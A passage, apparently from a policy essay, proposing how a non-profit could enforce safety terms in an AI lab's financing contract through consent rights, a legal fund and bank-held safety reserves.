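A revenue-free lab could have a non-profit sign the financing contract alongside the investors. The contract would then require the non-profit's written consent to waive or change any of the seven terms. This requirement should also cover mergers and transfers of the lab's models to another company. The founders should not be the only ones who choose the non-profit, since the Celgene holders had to replace a trustee they considered too close to the company it was meant to monitor.

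The non-profit would need to receive the outside evaluator's reports as soon as the investors did, and it would need money for lawyers. A $5m legal fund would cost less than the illustrative lab spends in a day.

The enforcer's hardest decision would come when a new investor demanded a waiver and the lab had five weeks of cash left. If the enforcer refused, the lab might close and its safety research might end too, but if it became known for giving in, later investors would ask for the same waiver. The contract could allow a compromise, such as suspending the budget floor for three months while keeping the outside tests.

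The lab can make enforcement easier by putting the safety account and the pause reserve with an independent bank that pays out only when the non-profit agrees. Managers who wanted to spend the money on training would then have to persuade the non-profit or go to court themselves. The bank could protect only the money already in the account, so the non-profit would have to negotiate again over safety spending from the next funding round.
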